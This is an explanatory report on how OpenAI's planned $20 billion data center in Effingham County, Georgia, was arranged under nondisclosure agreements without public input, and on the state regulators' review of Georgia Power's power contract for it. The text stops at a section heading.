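# How OpenAI's $20 billion data center plan in Effingham County, Georgia, was arranged without residents' knowledge

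## What did the newspaper report, and who made the deal?

Project Camellia is a data center campus that OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, plans to build near Rincon in Effingham County, Georgia, about half an hour's drive from downtown Savannah. A data center is one or more buildings that house computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. OpenAI announced the $20 billion project on July 22, 2026, and invited residents to an open house the next evening. By then the company had been talking confidentially with local officials for about nine months, and the public body that was the other party to the agreement had approved it the night before.

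In early August, Adam Van Brimmer of The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC) published an article on how the plan was arranged without residents' knowledge. Residents had been asking about this since the announcement. One of them, Mike Melton, wanted to know how "we didn't hear a peep about this until it was already done". Van Brimmer reviewed public records and interviewed two officials for an hour: County Manager Tim Callanan and Brandt Herndon, chief executive of the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority ("the development authority"). OpenAI and the electric utility Georgia Power also gave him information.

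He found that several acts, rather than a single decision, had shut the public out. About a year before OpenAI's first contact, the county had listed data centers as a use permitted by right, so owners of suitably zoned land could build them without a hearing on whether they belonged there. A conditional use, the stricter category, requires a public review of each proposal. Georgia Power then introduced OpenAI to the development authority in the fall of 2025. OpenAI insisted on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbade signers to reveal its interest in the county. The chosen site already had industrial zoning, so the company didn't need to request a rezoning. As a result, officials believed they never had to consult residents before the deal. Opponents have since filed three lawsuits that dispute, in part, whether the officials were right.

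### The campus and the county

The campus would take up about 1,400 of the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub's roughly 2,600 acres. The county's first filing with the state described four buildings with 4.4 million square feet of floor space. OpenAI has since redrawn the plan as six buildings without adding floor space, and the county commission approved that preliminary site plan in November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026). Construction should begin in early 2027.

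OpenAI committed to spend at least $20 billion to qualify for local tax incentives, but its vice president of compute strategy, Sachin Katti, expects the campus to cost more than $30 billion at full size, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre*, which cites Bloomberg. This is the first site where OpenAI is the lead designer and developer. Elsewhere it rents computing capacity from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and in July it was still choosing a partner to build and operate the Georgia campus, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*.

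Georgia Power is to supply the campus with 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, phased in from 2028 to 2032. That is as much as 2.25 million homes use, according to Van Brimmer's first story on the project, *OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia's coast* (2026). His August article compared it with the output of Plant McIntosh, the Georgia Power station near Rincon, which will produce 2.1 gigawatts once a new gas turbine is running. At full load, the campus would need about 50% more than that. OpenAI has agreed to cut its use by up to 1 gigawatt when the grid is under strain. It can do so because the servers will mostly train AI models, which can be paused, unlike online shopping or banking.

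The campus's water needs are less clear. The industrial park lies in a "red zone" where state regulators have reduced withdrawals from the Floridan aquifer, the underground source of the area's drinking water, to keep salt water from seeping in. The campus will have to use other supplies. OpenAI plans a closed loop, in which the same water repeatedly absorbs heat from the buildings and releases it to the outdoor air through heat exchangers. On a state form, the county's senior planner first answered "no clue" to a question about whether the water supply would be sufficient, according to The Current GA's *How much water will Effingham's OpenAI data center need* (2026). About a week later, she entered 30,000 gallons a day, roughly what 100 households use.

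That figure covers sinks, restrooms, kitchens and cleaning. It leaves out the water needed to fill the loops for the first time, which OpenAI could not estimate. Callanan guessed 25 million gallons, assuming about 25 loops that hold a million gallons each. Van Brimmer reported that a similar-sized OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, took 8 million. Effingham buys 4 million gallons of treated water a day from the city of Savannah, so even 25 million gallons would be a one-time use equal to about six days of those purchases.

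Most of the water would be used at power plants, many of which lose cooling water to evaporation. Kelly Sanders, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, calculated for The Current GA that generating the campus's electricity would consume 4 billion to 8 billion gallons a year, or 11 million to 22 million a day, if the campus ran at 80% of capacity. Akanksha Menon, who directs a water and energy laboratory at Georgia Tech, warned that air cooling may fall short on hot days, and the system would then have to evaporate some water or use more power. The 30,000-gallon figure is therefore reasonable for the taps and toilets but a poor estimate of the project's total water use.

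Effingham has about 75,000 residents, and its population doubled between 2000 and 2025. The county used to be mostly farmland with some commuter towns. Then the port of Savannah, ten miles from the county line, grew into one of the country's busiest cargo terminals. Warehouses and small manufacturers spread along the highway that links the port to Effingham and is the county's main road. The industrial park already holds about 6 million square feet of warehouse space. Callanan told Van Brimmer that he often hears complaints about truck traffic. He and other officials see it as an advantage that the data center would use land that might otherwise go to more warehouses.

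### The parties and their powers

OpenAI acted through an affiliate registered in Delaware, Octans GA LLC ("Octans"). The county listed Octans as the developer on the first state form, in care of the law firm Butler Snow, according to The Current GA's *$20 billion OpenAI data center to open in Effingham County* (2026). OpenAI publicly presented the project as a model of early engagement with a community, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*. "We believe showing up early is the right way to build trust," the company wrote in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), published the day after the vote.

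The development authority had the power to agree to the deal. An amendment to Georgia's constitution created it in 1968, and it may develop land, issue bonds for industry and reduce property taxes, according to the Site Selectors Guild's *Effingham County Industrial Development Authority*. It has a staff of four. The county commission appoints its eight board members, one from each of five districts and three municipalities, to four-year terms, according to a county staff report, *Industrial Development Authority Board Appointment* (Johnson, 2023).

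Georgia has many development authorities. The general state law on them, which FindLaw reproduces, makes each one "a public body corporate and politic", a legal person separate from the county or city that appoints its directors. Effingham's authority rests on its own amendment, but the arrangement is similar. Supporters say authorities can operate more like businesses and concentrate on one task. Critics object that their leaders do not answer directly to voters, and New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Public Authorities and Public Corporations* adds that authorities therefore tend to act more independently than ordinary government agencies. Effingham's authority owned the site and could grant the tax relief, which were the two things OpenAI wanted from local government. Its board could approve the terms itself, and did so on July 21 in a 26-page memorandum of understanding (MOU) with Octans.

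The elected county commission, with a chair and five other members, sets zoning and approves site plans. At the open house, commissioners told angry residents that the development authority had made the decisions and that they themselves had little influence, according to The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026). The authority did sign the contract, but the commission had appointed the authority's board and adopted the zoning that allowed the data center, and the site plan still needed the commission's approval. Callanan, who runs the county's administration, joined the talks in January 2026 and helped work out the tax figures.

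The school district also depends on property tax. Under the MOU, OpenAI will instead make an agreed yearly payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) at half the usual rate for 15 years. The discount includes school taxes, but the district did not sign the MOU. Its superintendent, Yancy Ford, was skeptical of a data center at first but came to support the project, and the district joined the county and the development authority in announcing it (Effingham County Industrial Development Authority, *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment*, 2026).

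Two private companies, Broe Real Estate Group and the railroad operator OmniTRAX, controlled the marketing of the land. They are the industrial park's master developer, working through Savannah Industrial Development LLC. A 2016 agreement lets them negotiate and sign contracts on the development authority's behalf.

Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, had its own incentive to find customers like OpenAI. In 2025 its regulator, the Public Service Commission (PSC), allowed it to add almost 10 gigawatts of capacity, nearly all of it for data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power gets largest federal energy loan to aid data center expansion* (2026). Georgia Power signed a separate 25-year agreement with OpenAI. The PSC, whose five members Georgians elect, could review that agreement but not veto it.

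The state also requires a Development of Regional Impact (DRI) review, which assesses how a large project will affect places beyond its own county. The review is advisory, and the local government makes the final decision. Effingham filed the first form on July 22, too late for the review to inform the vote on the MOU.

### What the article left open

Van Brimmer's account of why officials acted as they did comes largely from Callanan and Herndon, who had worked on the deal and were defending it, though he also included residents' objections. He did not date Georgia Power's introduction more precisely than "last fall," name the "Effingham officials" who had to sign NDAs, or go into the master developer's role or the notice given for the July 21 meeting. He wrote that it was still to be seen whether opponents could find a legal flaw in the process.

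Two local newsrooms fill many of these gaps. The Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*, published on July 28, reports that the development authority bought the land in 2006 and explains the 2016 agreement. It also dates the zoning change to January and April 2025, while Van Brimmer dates it to late 2024. The Current GA reported on the negotiations in the most detail, in *Anatomy of a secret Coastal Georgia data center deal*. Its reporters read more than 150 pages of agreements, minutes and tax data and filed 12 public records requests, some of which were still unanswered when they published. Their account of the talks relies partly on unnamed sources, so some of it is hard to check.

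Three residents sued OpenAI, the development authority and county officials on November 6. Their complaint, summarized in Infobae's *Vecinos de Georgia demandaron a OpenAI por ocultar un centro de datos* (2026), gives further dates. Its contents are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

### Timeline, October 2025 to August 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2025 | Herndon signs an NDA with OpenAI (alleged) | Complaint, via Infobae |
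| October 30, 2025 | Georgia Power brings OpenAI and the development authority together for their first meeting | The Current GA |
| December 2025 | The PSC approves Georgia Power's expansion plans | The Current GA |
| January 2026 | Callanan joins the talks | The Current GA |
| February 2026 | Other key officials, including the school superintendent, learn of the talks | The Current GA |
| March 2026 | The agreement covering the 1,400 acres moves forward | The Current GA |
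| April 21, 2026 | Herndon tells a town hall that the authority is not actively considering a data center | Effingham Herald, via The Current GA |
| Late April or May 2026 | County officials visit OpenAI's campus in Abilene; accounts of the date differ | The Current GA |
| May 6, 2026 | OpenAI and Georgia Power meet Governor Brian Kemp | The Current GA |
| July 13, 2026 | OpenAI releases Herndon from the NDA | The Current GA |
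| July 15, 2026 | Georgia Power and OpenAI send their draft contract to the PSC | The Current GA |
| July 21, 2026 | The development authority approves the MOU unanimously | The Current GA |
| July 22, 2026 | OpenAI and local leaders announce the project; the county files the first DRI form | The Current GA |
| July 23, 2026 | Residents question officials and OpenAI at the open house | The Current GA |
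| July 24, 2026 | Octans receives the deed to the land (alleged) | Complaint, via Infobae |
| July 29, 2026 | The county files the second part of the DRI | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| August 4, 2026 | The county commission adopts a zoning ordinance that residents later challenge in court | Infobae |

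## What part did Georgia Power play, and who checked its contract with OpenAI?

Georgia Power brought OpenAI to Effingham County and then signed a contract to sell the company electricity. Staff at the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) reviewed that contract for six weeks and won several concessions for the utility's other customers. The five elected commissioners never voted on the contract, and Georgia Power withheld its entire text from the public.

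### Why a utility looks for data centers

Georgia Power is a monopoly, so the PSC regulates its rates and profits. The company normally builds power plants and transmission lines and then collects the cost through customers' monthly bills, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power nuclear reactors to get huge face-lift, paid partly by Google* (2026). The bills also include a return for shareholders on the money invested. The company therefore profits from building more, as long as it can persuade regulators that customers will need the new plants, and data centers create that need.

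The Current GA reported that Georgia Power had set out to attract data centers to raise its earnings. A person familiar with the talks said the utility was meeting "all the hyperscalers", the handful of companies that build the largest data centers, and called data centers "their new business model". Georgia Power argued in *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025) that large new customers benefit everyone else by spreading its fixed costs more widely. It credited them with helping it freeze base rates, the main part of the bill, for three years.

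On December 19, 2025, seven weeks after OpenAI first met the development authority, the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) voted 5-0 to let Georgia Power add almost 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to the commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). The plan includes eight new gas plants, batteries and some solar power. PSC staff estimated that Georgia Power would have to collect $50 billion to $60 billion from customers over the coming decades to pay for it, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

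The staff at first resisted approving so much. Many of the expected data centers had not signed contracts, and staff analysts warned that existing customers could pay for power plants even if no one needed the electricity, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise* (2025). The staff dropped their resistance after Georgia Power agreed to cover the financial risk from 2029 to 2031. Two environmental groups, the Southern Environmental Law Center and the Sierra Club, have since asked a court to reverse the approval, arguing that Georgia Power never proved it needed all the new capacity.

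This dispute gives Georgia Power a reason to value OpenAI's business beyond the payments. The campus's contract is for 3,210 megawatts, equal to about a third of the capacity the PSC approved in December. The more of that capacity Georgia Power sells, the weaker the argument that it is overbuilding.

### How Georgia Power introduced OpenAI to Effingham

Georgia Power has been giving county governments information about data centers since at least February 2025, according to The Current GA. That month it gave a presentation to Effingham's county commissioners at their retreat, which was a public meeting but was held in Atlanta. According to Van Brimmer's August article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026), the presentation covered the utility's plans to generate more electricity across the state for data centers, and its only specific point about Effingham was that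 Plant McIntosh would get a new gas turbine.

Van Brimmer identified the retreat as the only public discussion of data centers as a permitted use, though nobody there debated whether the county wanted them. The county had already listed data centers as a permitted use by then, so the presentation at the retreat cannot have prompted the listing.

In October 2025 the commissioners held their annual retreat at a beach resort on St. Simons Island, again outside the county. The Current GA reported that a Georgia Power executive was the only person there who did not hold elected office. In a presentation that was closer to a sales pitch this time, the executive described how a data center could benefit Effingham's economy and offered hypothetical figures for the revenue it might bring. Neither newsroom reported that the utility named OpenAI at either retreat.

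Georgia Power's economic development staff then arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and the development authority, on October 30. The Current GA and Van Brimmer agree that the utility made the introduction. Callanan told the Effingham Herald that OpenAI began communicating with the county in early 2026. Both dates can be right, because the development authority is separate from the county, but Callanan's account leaves out the first months of talks and the utility's role in them.

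In the months before the July vote, county officials repeatedly told residents that they were not actively seeking a data center. This may have been literally true, since Georgia Power was seeking one.

From early 2026, OpenAI negotiated separately with the development authority, Georgia Power and the industrial park's master developer, and all three negotiations had to succeed. Two officials told The Current GA that county officials did not take part in the talks with Georgia Power or the developer. Herndon repeatedly asked for assurances that those talks were on track. The county was therefore offering tax relief to a project without knowing its electricity terms.

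On May 6, representatives of Georgia Power and OpenAI met Governor Brian Kemp in his office. They brought site engineers, which suggests that they discussed a particular site, but neither the company nor the governor's office would say what happened at what they called a "private meeting". That spring, state legislators had introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate or pause data center construction. House Speaker Jon Burns, who is from Effingham, backed one that would have protected consumers from higher electricity costs. The legislation stalled, so customers had to rely on the PSC's existing rules.

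### Why the site suited the utility

Effingham already had much of the equipment that a large electricity customer needs. High-voltage lines run through the county from Plant McIntosh. Two nuclear plants in the wider region, Hatch and Vogtle, together generate about 6.5 gigawatts, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. But that output is not spare power for OpenAI, because the plants already serve other customers, and Georgia Power owns only about half of Hatch.

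Georgia Power spokesman Joshua Peacock said the utility had enough capacity for the campus and other large customers it expects, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*. The utility can also trade electricity with neighboring states. But it still has to build substations and transmission lines, and in late August it was waiting for state permits to expand Plant McIntosh.

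The gas unit there is a target of the court challenge to the December approval. It would produce roughly 757 megawatts, less than a quarter of what OpenAI needs. Experts have testified that it may be the most expensive gas unit any company has proposed in the United States, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

### The gigawatt that OpenAI can give up

Under the contract, Georgia Power decides when the campus must give up its 1 gigawatt, a kind of arrangement the industry calls demand response. It has existed for decades, and grid operators used to phone steel mills and other large users to ask them to cut back, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*. Computers can now do this automatically in under a minute.

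A utility has to build enough capacity for the few hours when its customers use the most electricity, so it can build less if a large customer will use less in those hours. In its July announcement, Georgia Power (2026) said the arrangement would let it invest in fewer new plants to serve future growth, which would save customers money in the long term. It also said the commitment was among the largest by any single facility in the country.

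OpenAI can accept the cuts because no user waits for an answer while a model trains. Varun Sivaram, the founder of Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose, said in Fortune (2025) that users' questions to a popular AI service, unlike training, can't wait. But the operator can send them to a data center in another region where the grid is under less stress, he said. He estimated that data centers would have to cut back less than 2% of the time, or at most about 175 hours a year.

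Emerald AI and its partners tested the idea in Phoenix, cutting the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while maintaining service quality, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, has an interest in the result. The test supports the principle, but the cluster was tiny next to the Effingham campus, and OpenAI has promised a somewhat deeper cut of up to 31%.

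Peter Hubbard, a Democratic commissioner who criticized other parts of the contract, praised this term and said every data center contract should include one like it. No Georgia Power customer had made such an agreement before. Even with the full reduction, the campus would draw about 2,200 megawatts, slightly more than Plant McIntosh will produce. OpenAI acknowledges that flexible use cannot replace new plants and transmission lines, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026).

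### How the PSC reviews a large contract

In December 2024, Georgia Power asked the Georgia Public Service Commission for special rules for very large customers. It said that many prospective customers wanted more than 100 megawatts and that serving them would require considerable upfront investment. If a customer left early or never arrived, someone else would have to pay for the equipment. The commission approved the new rules in January 2025 and settled how to review contracts in April, in its *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations* (2025).

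The rules cover new customers that need 100 megawatts or more, and OpenAI needs 32 times that much. The main protection is a minimum bill. In each billing period, the customer pays the ordinary charge for its electricity or the minimum, whichever is higher. Georgia Power is supposed to set the minimum high enough to recover the cost of the plants and lines it needs to serve that customer. Under the draft terms the PSC considered, a customer that left early would owe the minimum bills for the rest of its contract.

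Georgia Power must file each contract at least 30 days before signing it. Public Service Commission staff can object if they think the terms leave other customers exposed, and the staff and the company then try to agree. If the staff do not object within 30 days, the contract takes effect without a vote. If they do object, the elected commissioners have another 30 days to act, and the contract still takes effect if the commissioners do nothing.

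The staff had asked for contract-by-contract review because they needed to see the actual amounts of the minimum bills. They considered Georgia Power's method for setting those bills reasonable in concept, but the company had not given them a calculation they could replicate.

Critics later questioned how much a departing customer would owe. Hubbard said loopholes allowed a company to make only four years of payments instead of 15, according to The Current GA's *State regulator reviews OpenAI Georgia Power contract* (2026). *Will the New OpenAI Data Center Raise Georgia Power Bills?* (2026), by the advocacy group Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, put it at two years of minimum bills. Both figures conflict with the PSC's description of the draft terms. Georgia Power has described a 25-year agreement with OpenAI, but the public copy of the contract did not show how many of those years carry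 minimum bills, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is right for OpenAI.

### Six weeks of review

Georgia Power filed a 100-page unsigned contract on July 15, six days before the development authority voted on its own agreement and a week before residents heard of the project. The company had redacted every page of the public copy as a trade secret, and Mark Woodall of the Sierra Club told the PSC that reading it had taken him about five seconds. Georgia Power had also redacted every page of the public copies of the six earlier contracts under the rules.

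Peacock explained the redaction to the Effingham Herald by saying that Georgia Power does not share any customer's private information and that disclosure would weaken both companies against competitors, eventually hurting ratepayers. That could justify hiding prices, but it is a weaker reason for hiding everything, as Jeff Beauvais of the coastal conservation group One Hundred Miles pointed out, because OpenAI and Georgia Power had already announced the campus's location and peak demand. Georgia Power later filed the signed contract as "trade secret in its entirety" but disclosed the exact contracted amount, 3,210 megawatts, in the cover letter (Haswell, 2026, *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*).

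In August, the Natural Resources Defense Council joined the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy in asking the staff to object (NRDC, 2026). The groups wanted the main terms made public, including the length of the contract, the minimum bills and the exit fees. They also asked that OpenAI put up collateral in cash or bank letters of credit, and that the commission consider requiring a vote on the largest contracts, such as those above 500 megawatts. Their expert witness, John Wilson, had testified in an earlier case that Georgia Power can sign a contract years before the next full study of its costs, and that by then it may be too late to correct a bad one.

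The staff had objections too. At a PSC meeting on August 13, a day before the deadline, utilities director Tom Bond said "unless the company agrees to certain changes, staff would file an objection". It would have been the first objection under the new rules, according to *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026). Hubbard said he was not comfortable leaving the review to the staff. Alicia Johnson, who is the other Democrat on the commission and whose district includes Effingham, said a customer this large should expect equally rigorous scrutiny.

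In a letter that day, Georgia Power's lawyer agreed to treat the contract as if the company had filed it on July 27, which extended the deadline to August 26, according to The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026). Patty Durand, founder of Georgians for Affordable Energy, noticed that the new date fell one day before the next meeting of the PSC's energy committee. She accused the utility of trying to keep the commissioners out of the decision, according to The Current GA's *PSC deadline arrives for Georgia Power's 3.2 gigawatt OpenAI data center contract* (2026).

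The date alone does not prove that. An objection on August 26 would have given the commissioners 30 days to act, and they could have done so at their meeting the next day. But Georgia Power and the staff reached a settlement, which removed any need for the commissioners to act, and filed a joint statement about an hour before the 4 p.m. deadline. The staff did not object, and the contract took effect without a vote.

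Hubbard said the commission normally considers plans for new demand in a contested case, with public input and outside parties who can examine confidential information under nondisclosure agreements. The OpenAI contract got none of this, though it alone was far larger than the additions the commission typically approves in such cases.

### What Georgia Power conceded

In its most important concession, Georgia Power agreed in the joint statement to the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) that if a data center leaves early, it will not seek the resulting shortfall from customers that use less than 100 megawatts, which means households and nearly all businesses. The company must also tell the commission within 15 days if a large customer gives notice that it is leaving.

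Georgia Power will calculate any shortfall for all its large data centers under the new rules combined. It will add up the forecast cost of serving them, then subtract what they pay over their initial contract terms, any exit payments, and whatever it saves or earns by finding other uses for the capacity. If OpenAI left $1 billion of its costs unpaid while the others paid $1 billion more than theirs, there would be no shortfall. The PSC will decide what happens to any shortfall, and may charge it to other large customers.

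This is an improvement for households, but it has gaps. The calculation uses forecast costs, so it does not appear to cover a plant that costs more to build than Georgia Power expected. It also covers only the initial contract terms, while power plants and lines often last 30 years or more. Either side can ask to revisit the agreement if the law changes.

Liz Coyle, who directs the consumer group Georgia Watch, said the statement was "full of 'ifs'" that could still let costs reach other customers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*. Maggie Shober, research director at the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, said Georgia Power had not explained how it calculates the cost of serving data centers, or what would happen if OpenAI used less power and the utility could not find another buyer.

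The contract remains secret, but the staff won some disclosure. Georgia Power agreed to publish a summary of the OpenAI contract within ten days and a summary of each later contract when it files one. It will also report publicly twice a year on its data center customers as a group.

The best-known concession is a promise to put at least $15 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill from 2029 to 2031, up from the $8.50 promised in December. Georgia Power describes this as savings of $180 a year, and its chief executive, Kim Greene, said data centers were "paying more so families and small businesses can pay less". The company expects about $950 million a year in additional revenue from all large customers, not just OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Georgia Power gets clearance to serve OpenAI's massive AI data center*.

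Downward pressure means that base rates will be $15 lower than they would have been without the data centers' money, but bills may still rise. If other costs add $20 to the monthly bill, the household pays $5 more than before. Those costs include fuel and storm repairs, according to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026). Data centers may themselves raise fuel prices. PSC staff found that adding large new customers raised fuel prices per unit by 5% to 11% for everyone, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) reported.

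Georgia Power owes the full $15 only if the PSC approves enough large contracts to cover the capacity it authorized in December. But the promise is more concrete than a general pledge, because the company must assume a minimum amount of revenue from large customers when it calculates its next rates. If the data centers then pay less, the company should bear the difference during those three years.

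The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy is skeptical because of an earlier promise. Georgia Power had agreed to provide at least $2.89 a month of downward pressure from 2026 to 2028. According to testimony the group cites, the company never produced verifiable evidence that it had done so, and once told regulators it did not have the calculation.

The group also estimated how a campus this size could affect bills. Households now pay about half the cost of Georgia Power's plants, based on peak demand of about 16 gigawatts. Adding 3.2 gigawatts for OpenAI would cut their share to about 42%, but new plants cost about twice as much per gigawatt as older ones. If the existing plants cost $100, the additional ones would cost $40, and households would owe about $58 instead of $50. They would avoid that increase if OpenAI paid the whole $40. OpenAI and Georgia Power say OpenAI will pay its full costs,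 but the numbers that would confirm this are in the redacted contract.

Alicia Johnson, who had called for more scrutiny in August, accepted the settlement and said it gave households and small businesses "meaningful protections". Hubbard welcomed the stronger guarantee but still thought the contract had deserved a closer look. He compared the guarantee to a promissory note and said a future commission would need three votes to enforce it. His Republican opponent in the November election, former commissioner Fitz Johnson, thought the existing rules were strong enough but agreed that they would protect nobody without enforcement.

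Hubbard won that election, and Shelia Edwards won a second seat for the Democrats. With Alicia Johnson, they will hold three of the five seats, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (2026). Georgia Power is due to file its next base rate case on July 1, 2028, the same year the first electricity should reach the campus.

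## Who knew about the talks, and what were they forbidden to say?

Brandt Herndon, the development authority's chief executive, was under an NDA with OpenAI for most of the talks, and County Manager Tim Callanan may have been too. But the school superintendent and several elected commissioners also knew, some for months, and had not signed an NDA. Officials who have explained their silence mostly say they didn't want to scare OpenAI away. The NDA kept Herndon from discussing OpenAI's project, but it does not seem to have stopped anyone from discussing data centers in general.

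### Who signed an agreement

Infobae reports that the residents who sued in November allege Herndon signed his NDA on October 27, 2025. The date is plausible because he first met OpenAI three days later, and the company would have wanted him to sign before they talked. OpenAI released him from it on July 13, 2026, according to records that The Current GA obtained.

Local newsrooms have described the agreement without quoting it. The fullest description comes from Herndon, who told the Effingham Herald that the agreement prohibited officials from publicly discussing the project before the announcement. He also said the authority honors any NDA it has to sign. OpenAI was considering several locations at the time, and Van Brimmer reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that keeping the competing communities quiet protected the company's negotiating power.

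Herndon's description does not quite fit the other evidence. If the July 13 release was complete, he was free to speak nine days before the announcement. The NDA also did not cover every official who knew about the project.

It is less clear whether Callanan signed one. The November plaintiffs allege that after Herndon signed, OpenAI circulated similar agreements among other officials, including Callanan, but Infobae's summary of the complaint gives no signing date for him.

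At a commission meeting on August 4, Chairman Damon Rahn responded to claims that commissioners had made secret deals. He said that the elected officials on the panel had signed "zero NDAs" and that the county had "zero agreements with OpenAI at this time," according to the Effingham Herald's *Project Camellia*. If he was right, no NDA stopped the commissioners from telling their constituents what they knew. His statement about NDAs does not cover Callanan, who is an employee. His statement about agreements would contradict the allegation about Callanan if Callanan signed on the county's behalf.

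### Officials who knew without signing

The group that knew about the talks grew slowly. The Current GA reported that by about March 2026 it included the school superintendent, Yancy Ford, and some of the commissioners, none of whom were subject to NDAs. On the day of the announcement, Commissioner Jamie DeLoach said he and his colleagues had asked tough questions about the environmental impact and other issues, according to Axios. They had therefore known about the plan before it was announced.

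Most of the dates below come from The Current GA.

| Who | When they learned | NDA with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt Herndon, development authority | October 2025 | Yes, until July 13, 2026 |
| Tim Callanan, county manager | January 2026 | Alleged |
| Yancy Ford, school superintendent | February 2026 | No |
| Some county commissioners | By about March 2026 | No |
| Governor Brian Kemp | By May 2026 | None reported |
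| Public Service Commission | By July 15, 2026 | None reported |
| Effingham Herald | July 20, 2026 | No, but officials demanded an embargo |
| Most residents | July 22, 2026 | No |

It isn't clear whether Herndon's agreement let him share the secret with colleagues who had not signed one, or whether OpenAI gave him permission. The company evidently did not object, because it later showed some of them around its Texas campus.

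At the open house on July 23, Roger Burdette, the commissioner whose district includes the site, explained why he had kept quiet. Two constituents, Larry Holloway and Scott Gordy, pressed him for about 15 minutes, according to The Current GA's *2 Effingham voters quiz their commissioner* (2026). Burdette said there had been "nothing in writing" until the last minute, so he had nothing he could tell the public. He also said OpenAI was looking at other places and "no one wanted to scare them away."

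The lack of a document is a weak excuse, because Burdette could have told residents that OpenAI was interested without having a contract to show them. Callanan told The Current GA in late July that OpenAI had offered an official agreement about a month earlier, which would have been roughly four weeks before the vote, so the county, at least, had something on paper by then. The November plaintiffs allege that the industrial park's developer had signed a land purchase agreement with OpenAI's affiliate as early as May, according to IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings* (2026).

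Burdette's other reason is more substantial. OpenAI could have gone elsewhere, and he believed the campus would eventually let the county eliminate property taxes. But he still chose what his constituents should know. When he told the small crowd around him to trust the county's leaders, one man replied, "You never even asked us what we thought."

Eric Johnson sits on the development authority's board and was formerly the highest-ranking member of the Georgia Senate. He told a Georgia Public Broadcasting reporter that if the authority had put the plan before the public, "they'd have said, 'No data center' based on misinformation," according to AJC's *OpenAI's massive Georgia data center project faces legal challenges* (2026). He later declined to comment further. The November plaintiffs say he also said that "we" are not a democracy.

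Tom Jordan, who lives on the same road as the site, had voiced a similar suspicion at the open house. He said officials "knew it wouldn't advance" if they consulted the community first, according to AJC's *Hot topic, cool reception. Residents denounce proposed OpenAI data center* (2026). Johnson also expected residents to object, though he thought their objections would have rested on false information. Johnson is only one of eight board members, but his remark is the clearest evidence that fear of public opposition contributed to the secrecy, as well as OpenAI's demand for confidentiality.

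### A negotiation with little on paper

In early 2026, Herndon spoke with OpenAI by video several times a week. Officials avoided putting many details in writing, The Current GA reported. The tax calculations were an exception. A person familiar with the talks described "spreadsheet upon spreadsheet upon spreadsheet," and the authority later released its revenue estimates at the newsroom's request.

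This made the talks harder to discover. Kristen Stampfer, who founded the regional nonprofit Coastal Communities United, had heard rumors of a data center in Effingham by April and asked for public records. The county said it had no matching records, and the development authority denied her request, according to the Statesboro Herald's *SE Georgia leaders discuss data centers as community concerns rise* (2026).

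The county's answer may have been accurate, even though its manager had been in the talks for about three months. Georgia's open-records law only gives residents access to existing records, so it helps little when officials negotiate by video and write little down. The shortage of records also makes it hard to check what officials said later, including about a trip to Texas.

### The trip to Abilene

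In late April or May, a group of officials including Callanan, Ford, county commissioners and members of the development authority visited OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI's vice president for communications told The Current GA that the company wanted to help answer officials' skepticism about data centers. The newsroom also reported in its August investigation that local officials who already supported the project had recommended visits to existing facilities, including Abilene.

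Callanan said the group stayed overnight and spent one working day there. They saw operating data centers with closed-loop cooling, the system OpenAI plans for Effingham, and walked through an inactive one to get a sense of its size. He recalled that people "didn't have to yell in order to hear each other." The officials also asked local representatives for advice, and Abilene's municipal leaders spoke highly of the company.

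The visit seems to have persuaded Burdette, who told Holloway and Gordy that he had been skeptical until he saw a data center himself and found it "quieter than a machine shop." He got useful evidence about noise inside the campus, but OpenAI led the tour, and he could not learn in a day there what living next to the site is like.

Accounts conflict on who paid for the trip. Burdette told constituents on July 23 that OpenAI had paid for his visit, and Holloway and Gordy asked him, "Just whose side are you on?" The Current GA first reported that the company had paid to fly the delegation to Texas. It revised this in August, citing a person familiar with the trip who said the officials had paid their own airfare and the development authority had paid for the hotels. The newsroom requested expense records but had not received them when it published.

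The later account, that the authority paid, is more detailed, but it rests on one unnamed person and contradicts a commissioner who described his own trip. Receipts would show who paid. If OpenAI did, it gave officials free travel while seeking tax relief from the county. If the authority did, it spent public money on a trip that residents knew nothing about.

Officials had a chance to question OpenAI and inspect its work before the vote, but residents did not. Diane Kreinbrink of Rincon said the July open house "would have been helpful six months ago," the Effingham Herald reported.

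### What officials said in public

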